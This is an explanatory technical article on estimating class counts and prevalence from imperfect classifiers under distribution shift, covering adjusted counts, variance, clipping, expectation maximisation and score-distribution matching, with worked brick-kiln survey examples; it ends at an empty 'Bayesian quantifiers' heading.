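# Estimating counts and prevalence from imperfect classifiers under distribution shift

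## Why counting a classifier's positives gives the wrong total

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Given an email, it returns "spam" or "not spam"; given a satellite image, "brick kiln" or "no brick kiln". Many people who run a classifier over a large collection want a total, such as the number of kilns in a country, or a share, such as the proportion of posts about a candidate that are favourable, rather than the individual labels. The target population is the full set of items that the published figure is about. The prevalence, p, is the share of those items that truly belong to the class of interest, and multiplying it by the size of the target population gives the count.

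The obvious way to estimate prevalence is to run the classifier, count the items it labels positive (the flagged items) and report their share of the total. This method, called classify and count, gives the right answer if the classifier is perfect but usually not otherwise, and the error can be large even when almost every label is correct. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, who study machine learning in official statistics, warn that adding up the predictions of an accurate algorithm often gives a biased result. Bias is error that leans in one direction, so a bigger collection does not average it away, and ten times as many images produce ten times the surplus.

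### Labelling items and estimating shares

*Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) uses two customer surveys to distinguish classification from estimating a share, which machine learning researchers call quantification. A phone company that classifies free-text answers to find customers about to leave needs each label to be right, because it may call those customers with a better offer. A fast-food company that asks what people think of onions in cheeseburgers needs quantification, because it only wants to know how many people like them, not who they are.

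A classifier can be good at labeling individual items but bad at counting the positives among them. Researchers often grade classifiers by the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives the classifier flags, FP the number of negatives it wrongly flags, and FN the number of positives it misses. Esuli and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same test items. One makes 10 false positives and 10 misses, and the other makes 8 false positives and 10 misses. The second has the better F1 score, but its total is two short, while the first's total is exactly right. An accurate count requires only a small difference between FP and FN, even if their sum is too large for good classification.

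The gap can be much wider than two items. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) trained a text classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative documents. It reached an F-measure of nearly 90% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Forman then ran the classifier on test sets with different shares of positives. It counted too many positives when they were rarer than in training and too few when they were more common.

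### The flagged-share identity

Three rates describe a classifier's errors. The true positive rate (tpr), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real positives that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of real negatives that it flags, which is one minus the specificity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real positives. Analysts measure all three on a validation set of labelled items, which often comes from another place or date.

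Each of the first two rates uses items from only one class, so neither depends directly on how common that class is. Precision depends on prevalence because it combines items from both classes.

The flagged share follows from tpr, fpr and p. Take a population of N items, of which pN are positive. The classifier flags tpr × pN of the positives and fpr × (1 − p)N of the negatives. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

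flagged share = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)

The equation is exact as long as tpr and fpr are the rates in the target population, which may differ from those on the validation set. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive the same equation for medical tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Epidemiologists, including those at the Bristol Vaccine Centre, call the left-hand side the apparent prevalence. Solving the equation for p gives the standard correction, called the adjusted count.

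Subtracting p from both sides shows where the error comes from:

flagged share − p = fpr × (1 − p) − (1 − tpr) × p

The first term on the right is the share of items that the classifier wrongly flags, and the second is the share that it misses. The total is right only if the two are equal, and for given error rates that happens at a single prevalence:

p = fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr)

Below that balance point classify and count reports too many positives, and above it too few.

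### A survey of brick kilns

In a hypothetical survey, a team searches 1,000,000 satellite tiles for brick kilns. On the validation tiles, its classifier flags 90% of the tiles with a kiln and 1% of those without one, so tpr is 0.90 and fpr is 0.01. Even if both rates hold in the search area, which is a generous assumption, the result depends on how many kilns there are.

| True prevalence | Kiln tiles | Kiln tiles flagged | Other tiles flagged | Total flagged | Precision | Labels correct |
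|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | 188,000 | 96% | 97.2% |
| 9.09% | 90,909 | 81,818 | 9,091 | 90,909 | 90% | 98.2% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 | 65% | 98.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8% | 99.0% |

At a prevalence of 2%, the classifier flags 27,800 tiles when 20,000 contain a kiln, which is 39% too many. At 0.1%, it flags about 10,900 when 1,000 contain a kiln, nearly eleven times the true number. Accuracy rises from 98.8% to 99.0% because more of the tiles are easy negatives, so a team that reported only accuracy would not see that its total had got worse.

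The total is wrong because the classifier mistakenly flags one per cent of the empty tiles. With about a million empty tiles, that is about 10,000 false positives, and the number barely changes as kilns become rarer. Even an area of the same size with no kilns would yield about 10,000 flagged tiles.

Counting positives also distorts comparisons between places or years. If the true number of kiln tiles falls from 20,000 to 1,000, a 95% drop, the flagged total falls only from 27,800 to 10,890, or 61%. If the error rates stay constant, the flagged total still changes in the right direction, but by the wrong amount.

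Most classifiers score each item and flag those above a threshold. The threshold at which false positives and misses cancel changes with prevalence, so making the classifier stricter doesn't reliably correct the total. If tpr stayed at 0.90, balancing the errors at a prevalence of 2% would require a false positive rate of about 0.2%, or one empty tile in 490. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would require one in 9,990. In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers tpr, which changes the required false positive rate again. Forman calls balancing the errors during training ill-conceived because the right balance depends on the class proportions in the new data, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

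The same arithmetic affects medical surveys, where the classifier is a laboratory test. Edwards and colleagues examine a health study in East Africa in which 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, which would mean that about seven of the 12 positive results were false. The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, so the survey provides little information about the true prevalence except that 5.3% is an unreliable estimate of it.

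### Which way the error leans

The kiln classifier overcounts because kilns are rarer than its balance point of about 9%. When a classifier is trained on examples, the proportions in the training data strongly influence its balance point.

Esuli and colleagues show this with 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive. They trained nine classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews, with positive shares from 10% to 90%, then applied each classifier to test sets with positive shares from 0% to 100%. Every classify-and-count estimate fell between the true share and the training share, very often closer to the training share. A learning algorithm learns how common each class is in the training data as well as what each class looks like, and both affect how it classifies new data.

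A classifier's count of a rare class can be too low or too high. If positives are also rare in the training data, an algorithm that minimises errors tends to favour the majority class and miss more positives than it falsely adds. But developers who need to detect something rare often collect all the positives they can find and discard many of the negatives, because an algorithm can learn almost nothing from a training set with one positive in a million. A classifier trained on such an enriched set tends to overcount when run on the natural population.

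In Forman's experiments on 21 text classification tasks, adding training data did not make classify and count converge on the true count. Matching the class proportions of the training set to those of the test set did not solve the problem either. For test sets with 20% positives, the method did best when about 30% of the training examples were positive.

Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, examined proposals to train classifiers specifically for counting, so that the result needs no correction. Tasche concludes that these can work in principle if the classifier flags the right number of items on the training data and the prevalence in the target data is the same or nearly the same. These conditions are narrow, and Esuli and colleagues observe that if nothing has changed between the training data and the target population, the analyst can report the training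 prevalence without classifying anything.

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews and varied the share of positive reviews in the training and test sets separately. When the two shares matched, classify and count was off by 3.5 percentage points on average. The error rose to about 17 points when the shares were 50 points apart, and to about 48 points when they were 90 points apart.

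### Three kinds of shift

The target population can differ from the validation set in several ways, and a correction that works for one kind of difference can fail for another. The standard way to classify these differences is by which relation between an item's features (what the classifier sees) and its class stays the same across the two.

In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of features within each class, P(features | class), stays the same. For example, influenza is more common in winter than in summer, but patients with influenza have the same symptoms in either season. Both tpr and fpr therefore carry over to the new data, but precision changes with prevalence. In the kiln survey, the same classifier with the same error rates has a precision of 65% at one prevalence and 8% at another.

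Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the probability of the class given an item's features, P(class | features), stays fixed. For example, a cold month has more days near freezing than a mild one, and so more snow, but a day with a given temperature, pressure and humidity is equally likely to bring snow in either month. The classifier's tpr and fpr generally change under this kind of shift, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes within both the positives and the negatives.

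Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and class. If a shop decides that a review needs four stars rather than three to count as positive, some reviews change class even though their text stays the same. This changes P(class | features), and everything else may change too. González and colleagues consider only the case where the overall distribution of features, P(features), stays the same, because the problem would be essentially unlearnable if everything could change. They knew of no quantification method designed to counter concept shift. They think any remedy has to include further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

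Asking what causes what can help identify the type of shift. An author's identity shapes the style of a text, so a change in who is writing is naturally a prior probability shift. Weather conditions determine whether it snows, so a change in those conditions is naturally a covariate shift. Esuli and colleagues give both examples, but admit that the direction of causation is sometimes unclear and that several shifts can occur together. A kiln affects how its tile looks, which suggests prior probability shift when the survey moves to a district with fewer kilns. That holds only if the tiles without kilns also look the same as before. A district full of look-alikes, negatives that the classifier often mistakes for kilns, would raise the false positive rate.

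### Where the field came from, and its names

The problem predates machine learning. Esuli and colleagues trace the first known technique for addressing it to Gart and Buck's 1966 work on screening tests, the quick, imperfect tests epidemiologists use to look for disease in a population. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment now named after them.

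In computer science, Lewis described a task of "counting" class members in 1995, but this attracted almost no attention. In the early 2000s several groups began to estimate class proportions in new data, mainly to label individual items better. Forman made the total itself the goal, named the task quantification in 2005, and in 2008 published the definition that later authors usually cite. Under that definition, the task is to estimate the class proportions in a test set accurately without assuming a large training set drawn at random from the same distribution.

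The literature remains scattered, and searching it takes several terms. Quantification is also called learning to quantify, supervised prevalence estimation, class prior estimation, class distribution estimation and class probability re-estimation. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) adds class ratio estimation. Prior probability shift is also called label shift, target shift, prior shift, class-prior change and global drift. The term "distribution shift" can mislead, because Esuli and colleagues use it for a change in class proportions, whatever the cause.

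Practitioners have been slow to act on this. In 2016 and 2017, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included tasks in which entrants had only to estimate the shares of positive and negative tweets. Most entrants built a sentiment classifier, sometimes a sophisticated one, and counted its outputs.

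## Correcting the count with known error rates

Because the flagged share depends on prevalence only through tpr and fpr, anyone who knows the two rates can work back from the flagged share to the prevalence. Collecting the terms in p turns the flagged-share identity into

flagged share = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × p

and solving for p gives the adjusted count, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

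p = (flagged share − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

The subtraction removes the flags that would appear even if there were no positives. The division corrects for the fact that each extra percentage point of prevalence raises the flagged share by only tpr − fpr points. This divisor is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random.

In the kiln survey with a true prevalence of 2%, the classifier flags 2.78% of tiles. Subtracting the fpr of 1% leaves 1.78%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 2%, or 20,000 kiln tiles instead of 27,800. The correction adjusts the total but does not identify which of the flagged tiles contain a kiln.

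Edwards and colleagues note that the formula works even for a classifier that does worse than chance, where J is negative. The formula fails if J is zero, because the flagged share then equals fpr whatever the prevalence.

### The assumption behind the formula

The formula requires the target population's tpr and fpr, but the analyst has only the validation set's, so the adjusted count assumes that these rates are equal. They are equal under prior probability shift, because the features within each class have the same distribution in the validation set and the target population. If those distributions differ, the rates could still be equal, but only by coincidence. The validation set must also exclude the classifier's training examples, on which it usually makes fewer errors.

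Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, proposes Fisher consistency as a minimum standard for methods that estimate prevalence. A method is Fisher consistent if it gives exactly the right answer when applied to the whole population. The adjusted count meets this standard under prior probability shift because the error rates are the same in both populations. With unlimited data, the analyst knows those rates and the flagged share exactly, so the formula gives the true prevalence p, whatever its value. Classify and count does not meet the standard because it is right at only one prevalence.

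Tasche uses the standard to rule out methods that give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. One of these is CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly retrains a classifier, each time weighting false positives and false negatives according to its latest estimate of prevalence. Earlier experiments had found it at least as good as the adjusted count. Tasche proved that its estimates converge, but gave an example of prior probability shift in which they converge to the wrong value.

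A method can be Fisher consistent under one kind of shift but not another. Tasche describes a wider kind of shift, in which the appearance of both classes may change as long as the likelihood ratio between the classes stays the same for each possible appearance. Under this shift, expectation maximisation, which uses the classifier's full scores, is Fisher consistent, but the adjusted count is not.

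### How errors in the rates affect the estimate

Fisher consistency does not indicate how far off an estimate will be with a limited amount of data. The variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its own mean, has three sources, and J² divides all of them:

variance ≈ [V + tpr(1 − tpr)p²/m + fpr(1 − fpr)(1 − p)²/r] / J²

Here m and r are the numbers of positives and negatives in the validation set, and V is the variance of the flagged share. Edwards and colleagues give the formula for a survey that samples n people, where V is the flagged share times the unflagged share, divided by n. The kiln team classified every tile, so the number of kilns is fixed and only the classifier's errors vary. For that case, *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller V, equal to [p × tpr(1 − tpr) + (1 − p) × fpr(1 − fpr)]/n.

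Suppose the team measured fpr on 2,000 tiles without kilns and tpr on 500 with them. The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, that each source would produce alone.

| Source of error | True prevalence 2% | True prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| fpr, from 2,000 negatives | ±0.48 | ±0.49 |
| tpr, from 500 positives | ±0.06 | ±0.003 |
| Chance in the flagged total | ±0.02 | ±0.02 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from fpr. A rate of 1% in 2,000 tiles means 20 false positives, and another sample of 2,000 could easily have produced 15 or 25. The corrected prevalence would then be 2.3% with 15 or 1.7% with 25, instead of 2%. An error in fpr matters more than an error in tpr because it applies to the 98% of tiles without a kiln, while an error in tpr affects only the other 2%.

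At a prevalence of 2%, the team can report a useful range of about 15,000 to 25,000 kiln tiles. At 0.1%, where the true number is 1,000, the interval runs from below zero to about 5,900. Classifying more tiles would barely help. To distinguish 0.1% from zero, the team would need to check about 50,000 negatives, 25 times as many as it has.

J² appears in the formula because the flagged share can only range from fpr, when there are no positives, to tpr, when everything is positive. Prevalences from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to flagged shares within an interval of width J. Converting the flagged share back to prevalence multiplies any error in it by 1/J and its variance by 1/J². For the kiln classifier, this adds only 26% to the variance. A J of 0.5 multiplies the variance by 4, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by 25.

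A change in prevalence can be easier to estimate than the prevalence itself. If the same error rates apply in two years, subtracting one adjusted count from the other cancels the fpr in the numerator. The estimated change is then the difference between the two flagged shares, divided by J. If kiln prevalence fell from 2% to 0.1%, the team would estimate a fall of 1.9 points, with a margin of less than 0.1, so it could be confident of the decline even if it knew little about how many kilns remained.

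### When the raw count is closer to the truth

The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can make an estimate worse. Statisticians compare the raw and corrected counts by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The corrected count has the smaller error only if the correction reduces the squared bias by more than it increases the variance.

In the kiln survey at 2% prevalence, the raw figure is 0.78 percentage points too high, while the standard error of the corrected figure is about 0.25 points, so correcting is clearly better. Near the balance point of 9%, there is little bias to remove. With this validation set, the raw figure has the smaller mean squared error at any prevalence between roughly 7% and 12%. A larger validation set would narrow that range, and an analyst who doesn't know the prevalence can't be sure it falls there.

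The case for correcting is weaker in the East African HIV survey, where the correction lowered the prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. About four-fifths of the corrected figure's variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people. If 2.4% were the true prevalence, the raw figure would have a typical error of about 3.3 percentage points from bias and sampling together, slightly less than the corrected figure's 3.7. Reporting 5.3% would still be a poor choice, because an interval around it would not account for the bias. A better solution would be to measure the false positive rate more precisely.

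### Estimates below zero

The formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the flagged share is smaller than the measured fpr, and a prevalence above 100% whenever it is larger than the measured tpr. In the kiln survey at 0.1% prevalence, the classifier flags 1.089% of tiles. If the validation sample of 2,000 contained 22 false positives instead of 20, the measured fpr would be 1.1% and the estimate would be negative. With a true fpr of 1%, a sample of that size contains at least 22 false positives about 35% of the time.

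A negative estimate may therefore be due only to chance in the validation sample. Tasche lists two other possible causes: the shift may not be a prior probability shift, or the classifier's scoring function may be inaccurate because it was trained on too little data. An estimate many standard errors below zero suggests one of these causes rather than chance.

In practice, analysts truncate the estimate to the range from 0 to 1, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) explains. Clipping brings each impossible estimate closer to the truth, but when prevalence is low it also biases the average upwards, because it raises negative estimates to 0 and leaves overestimates unchanged. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, clipped kiln estimates would average about 0.16%. In an area of a million tiles with no kilns,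 they would average about 0.1%, or 1,000 kilns that don't exist. If a team clips the estimates for many districts and then adds them up, these errors accumulate, so it is better to sum the unclipped estimates and clip only the total.

The bias can be much larger with a weak classifier and little data. In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2019) simulated samples of 50 items with a true prevalence of 5%. The adjusted count averaged 13.4%, and about half the estimates were exactly 0% or 100%. Tasche thinks clipping is probably the cause.

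### Using scores and choosing thresholds

Turning each score into a yes or no throws information away. The probabilistic adjusted count, which Bella and others proposed in 2010, keeps the scores and replaces each of the three shares in the formula with an average:

p = (mean score in target − mean score of negatives) / (mean score of positives − mean score of negatives)

Suppose validation tiles with kilns score 0.80 on average and those without score 0.03. If the average across the target tiles is 0.0454, the estimated prevalence is (0.0454 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 2%. This works even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, as long as each class has the same average score in the validation and target tiles.

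An analyst who keeps the yes-or-no version can choose a threshold that suits the correction. Forman's Max rule uses the threshold with the largest J, and his T50 rule uses the one where tpr is 50%. For a rare class, the largest J is not necessarily best, because the variance depends mostly on fpr(1 − fpr)/J², and a stricter threshold can reduce fpr faster than it reduces J. If a stricter kiln threshold had a tpr of 60% and an fpr of 0.1%, the margin at a prevalence of 0.1% would shrink from 0.49 to 0.23 points, even though J would fall from 0.89 to about 0.60. But 2,000 validation negatives would then contain only about two false positives, so the team would need a larger sample to estimate the new fpr reasonably well.

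Tasche tested a rule that chooses the threshold to minimise this kind of variance. The chosen threshold usually gave shorter confidence intervals than other single thresholds, but its estimates were often too low. In one simulation with a true prevalence of 20%, the estimates averaged 17%.

Under prior probability shift, every threshold should give the same corrected prevalence apart from chance, which suggests combining the estimates. Forman's Median Sweep calculates an adjusted count at every threshold where J is above 0.25 and takes the median. The cut-off excludes extreme thresholds, where a small J makes the estimates erratic. Kloos and colleagues report that Median Sweep was the best method of its family in an earlier comparison of 24 methods, but they consider the 0.25 cut-off rather arbitrary.

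Their alternative, Continuous Sweep, fits a smooth curve to the scores of each class, averages the adjusted count over a continuous range of thresholds, and chooses the cut-off for J that minimises the variance. When the curves were known exactly, it had smaller errors than Median Sweep in all 54 simulated settings. But it fell behind Median Sweep when Kloos and colleagues fitted normal curves to increasingly skewed scores. They also compared the two methods on 5,000 sets of product reviews from LeQua2022, a quantification competition, this time fitting skewed curves. Continuous Sweep was closer to the truth in 2,957 of them, but an expectation maximisation method did better than either.

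All of these variants reduce random error, but if look-alikes have raised the false positive rate at every threshold, the median or mean of the estimates will still be too high.

### More than two classes

A survey might sort tiles into several classes, such as kilns, factories, houses and fields. The confusion matrix M then takes the place of tpr and fpr. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of items truly in class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If p is the list of true prevalences and q the list of shares that the classifier reports, then

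q = M p, and so p = M⁻¹ q

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M. With two classes this is the adjusted count again, and the determinant of M, which must not be zero if the inverse is to exist, is J. With more classes, the inverse becomes unstable when the classifier can barely tell two of them apart, and it can return negative shares.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced black-box shift estimation, which relies on the same inversion. It uses a matrix of joint frequencies (how often an item belongs to class j and receives label i), so its solution is the ratio of each class's new prevalence to its old one. Multiplying each ratio by the old prevalence gives the new one. The ratios can also weight the training examples when retraining the classifier for the new population.

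In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (del Coz, González and colleagues, 2022), Mirko Bunse compared ways of solving the equation on text data with 28 classes. Some methods search for the prevalences p that make M p as close as possible to q, without inverting M. The table shows each method's absolute error as a share of all items.

| Method | Adjusted count | Probabilistic version |
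|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0254 | 0.0246 |
| Each class against the rest | 0.0262 | 0.0262 |
| Matrix inverse | 0.0222 | 0.0195 |
| Pseudo-inverse, which always exists | 0.0177 | 0.0195 |
| Best fit among valid prevalences | 0.0158 | 0.0123 |
| Best fit using a soft-max function | 0.0130 | 0.0106 |

The two methods at the bottom allow only prevalences that are non-negative and add up to one, so they need no clipping afterwards. The soft-max version, which Bunse proposed, uses a function that turns any list of numbers into valid prevalences.

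Applying the two-class formula to each class separately was worse than no correction. Bunse attributes this to the clipping and rescaling that the method needs. A more fundamental flaw is that the method groups all the other classes together, although their proportions can change. If the classifier mistakes factories for kilns more often than it mistakes fields for kilns, the false positive rate for kilns rises where factories make up more of the other classes, even if factories and fields look the same as before.

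### Confidence intervals

The simplest confidence interval for an adjusted count treats tpr and fpr as known and accounts only for random variation in the flagged share. Tasche tested such intervals in simulations with 500 target items, a true prevalence of 20%, and a strong classifier trained on 33 positives and 67 negatives. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but across five methods they did so between 64% and 75% of the time.

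Bootstrapping fixed this. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the labelled positives, the labelled negatives and the target items, recalculates the estimate each time, and takes the range of the middle 90% of the results. These intervals contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time, but for the ordinary adjusted count they were about twice as wide, at 15 to 17 percentage points instead of about 8. Tasche ran each simulation only 100 times, so small differences in coverage mean little.

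In most of the simulations, the ordinary adjusted count had the longest intervals. The probabilistic version and maximum likelihood, which expectation maximisation can compute, had the shortest reliable ones. A better classifier also shortened the intervals. With 500 items and exactly known error rates, the adjusted count's interval was 8.5 points wide with a strong classifier and 19 points wide with a weak one. Forman's argument that a good correction lets analysts use a much less accurate classifier holds for bias, but Tasche's results suggest that a weak classifier can leave an interval too wide to be useful.

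Using almost a million simulated data sets, Flor and colleagues also found that the intervals from four traditional methods contained the true prevalence much less often than they should. Three of these methods treat the error rates as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for error in the rates but assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. A newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel and a Bayesian method both performed as intended. The Bayesian method, which never produces a negative estimate, starts by treating every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It represents the uncertainty in each error rate with a probability distribution based on the validation counts, then updates the prevalence and both error rates using the number of positive tests.

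Flor and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method, but their simulations suited it because they drew the true prevalences evenly from 0% to 100%, exactly as the method assumes. As a result, only about one simulated population in 100 had a prevalence below 1%. For a rare target, an analyst would need to check how much the assumption of evenly spread prevalences affects the estimate.

The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty in fpr, which matters when targets are rare. If the validation sample contains no false positives, no resample will contain any either, so the interval is computed as if fpr were exactly zero. But finding none in 2,000 negatives is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%, which would produce about 1,500 false positives in a million tiles.

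## Estimating prevalence from the full distribution of scores

Most classifiers give each item a score, and a yes-or-no label records only which side of a threshold the score falls on. Suppose the kiln classifier scores each tile from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. The team sorts its validation scores into four bins:

| Score | Share of tiles with a kiln | Share of tiles without one |
|---|---|---|
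| 0 to 0.25 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60% | 0.1% |

The two upper bins together make up the tpr of 90% and the fpr of 1%. At a prevalence of 2%, 92% of the tiles in the top bin contain a kiln, compared with 40% of those in the bin below, but a count of flagged tiles weights tiles from both bins equally.

A method that keeps the bins separate can rely more on the cleaner one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 95% margin from having only 2,000 validation negatives would fall from 0.49 percentage points to about 0.23. The stricter threshold discussed earlier gives the same gain, but this method doesn't require the team to pick one. It has the same weakness, though, because only about two of the 2,000 negatives would land in the top bin.

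A score is calibrated if it equals the share of positives among the items that receive it, so that 80% of the tiles scoring 0.8 contain a kiln. Calibration holds only at a particular prevalence. The share of tiles in the top bin that contain a kiln is 99.8% if half of all tiles have kilns, 92% if 2% do, and 38% if 0.1% do. Scores calibrated on training data rich in kilns are therefore too high where kilns are rare, and averaging them overstates the prevalence.

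### Expectation maximisation

Around 2000, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker were mapping land cover from satellite images. A classifier trained on one map did not suit another, because the shares of the 11 classes, such as forest, roads and farmland, varied from map to map (Saerens and Decaestecker, 2022, *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*). In 2002 the three published a way to adjust the classifier's scores to a new map, which also estimates the class shares in that map.

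The method alternates between two steps. Let s be an item's score, p₀ the prevalence in the training data and p the current estimate for the target population, which starts at p₀. The expectation step adjusts every score to the current estimate:

adjusted score = (p/p₀)s / [(p/p₀)s + ((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))(1 − s)]

This is Bayes' rule with the old prevalence divided out and the new one put in. The maximisation step then replaces the estimate with the average adjusted score:

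new p = sum of adjusted scores / number of target items

With more than two classes, each class's score is multiplied by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

In this example, five target items have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training prevalence is 0.5. The table shows the adjusted scores in the first three iterations.

| Iteration | p at start | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | New p |
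|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.867 | 0.521 | 0.237 | 0.153 | 0.074 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.841 | 0.469 | 0.201 | 0.128 | 0.061 | 0.340 |

In the first iteration, p still equals p₀, so the scores don't change and their average is 0.42. This estimate is below the training prevalence, so the second iteration lowers every score, which lowers the average again. The steps get smaller and the estimate settles at about 0.29, where the average adjusted score equals the prevalence used to adjust the scores. Classify and count with a threshold of 0.5 would have given 0.40.

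The value it settles on is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely, which is the one that maximises

Σ log[p × s/p₀ + (1 − p)(1 − s)/(1 − p₀)]

This function is concave, so it has no false peaks, and Saerens and Decaestecker suggest that maximising it directly may be more stable than iterating. The iteration can get stuck if it puts every item in the same class, because the formula can't change p once it is exactly 0 or 1. They also report that the method sometimes adjusts too much.

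A more common problem is poor calibration. Suppose the classifier overstated the odds of a positive by a factor of two, so that the same five items scored 0.95, 0.75, 0.46, 0.33 and 0.18. Their order would be the same, and two would still be above 0.5. But with p₀ still at 0.5, expectation maximisation would settle at about 0.62 instead of 0.29, because inflated scores raise the estimate just as extra positives would.

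Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They drew test sets in which a few classes dominated, and used 2,500 validation images to calibrate the scores. Without calibration, the typical error in a class's prevalence was about 1.2 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of all the scores by one common factor, reduced the error only to about 1.0. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor and offset, reduced it to 0.3. The five-item example needs an offset because no common factor can undo a doubling of the odds.

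Zhang and colleagues also propose LEIP, which needs only rough calibration because it uses labels rather than averaging scores. It accepts the labels of the items with the most confident predictions and calculates their class shares. For each remaining item, from most to least confident, it adjusts the scores to the current shares, assigns the most likely class and updates the shares. Finally, it adjusts the scores of all the items to the resulting shares and counts their labels.

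On CIFAR-10 with vector scaling, LEIP's typical error was about 0.28 points against 0.30 for expectation maximisation under extreme shift, and 0.23 against 0.33 under moderate shift. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, expectation maximisation was more accurate in all nine settings that used temperature scaling, although Zhang and colleagues describe LEIP's improvement as consistent. Both data sets have classes that a classifier separates easily. LEIP assumes that confident labels are nearly all correct, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform with a weak classifier or a class that is easily confused with others.

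### Matching score distributions

Distribution matching measures how scores are distributed among known positives and known negatives, then finds the mixture of the two distributions that is closest to the distribution of target scores. It does not need calibrated scores, but like the adjusted count, it assumes prior probability shift.

González-Castro and colleagues developed a version called HDy, partly in work on boar semen samples. It sorts scores into bins and compares the target's share in each bin, a, with the mixture's share, b, using the Hellinger distance, √Σ(√a − √b)². The table shows HDy applied to the kiln survey at a true prevalence of 2%.

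| Score | Target tiles | Mixture with 1% kilns | Mixture with 2% kilns | Mixture with 3% kilns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 93.14% | 94.07% | 93.14% | 92.21% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.08% | 4.04% | 4.08% | 4.12% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.48% | 1.19% | 1.48% | 1.77% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.30% | 0.70% | 1.30% | 1.90% |
| Hellinger distance | | 0.033 | 0 | 0.027 |

The mixture with 2% kilns fits exactly. Real data rarely fit exactly because of random variation, so the method reports the prevalence whose mixture is closest to the observed distribution. With only two bins, it would give the same answer as the adjusted count. Because it searches only between 0% and 100%, it never returns an impossible prevalence, though many estimates for rare classes can still be zero.

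DyS, which Maletzke and colleagues introduced in 2019, generalises HDy to other distances, most often the Topsøe distance. Forman's mixture model compares cumulative distributions, which avoids bins with very few items. HDx matches the distribution of each feature separately and needs no classifier.

The position of the bins matters as well as their number. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) tested this by pushing simulated scores towards 1 without changing their order. The errors of HDy and DyS grew, and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often. Both methods used bins of equal width, so items increasingly fell into the same few bins. Bins containing equal numbers of validation items were unaffected, because their edges move with the scores. Igiraneza and colleagues chose eight bins. Using 16 or 32 improved precision only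 a little and sometimes made the intervals too narrow.

Kernel density methods replace the bins with smooth curves. Each validation item contributes a small bump centred on its score, and the bumps for a class add up to an estimate of that class's distribution. The estimate then depends on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, instead of the number of bins. The best-known family, KDEy, also works with many classes. It treats an item's scores for all classes as a single point, so it preserves patterns such as kilns also getting a high score for "factory".

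One member of the family, KDEy-ML, picks the prevalences that make the target scores most likely, as expectation maximisation does. KDEy-ML estimates the class distributions from validation data, while expectation maximisation infers their ratio from the scores and therefore depends on calibration. Distorted scores also increased KDEy-ML's errors in the simulations by Igiraneza and colleagues, because a fixed bandwidth blurs scores that are squeezed together.

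### Bayesian quantifiers

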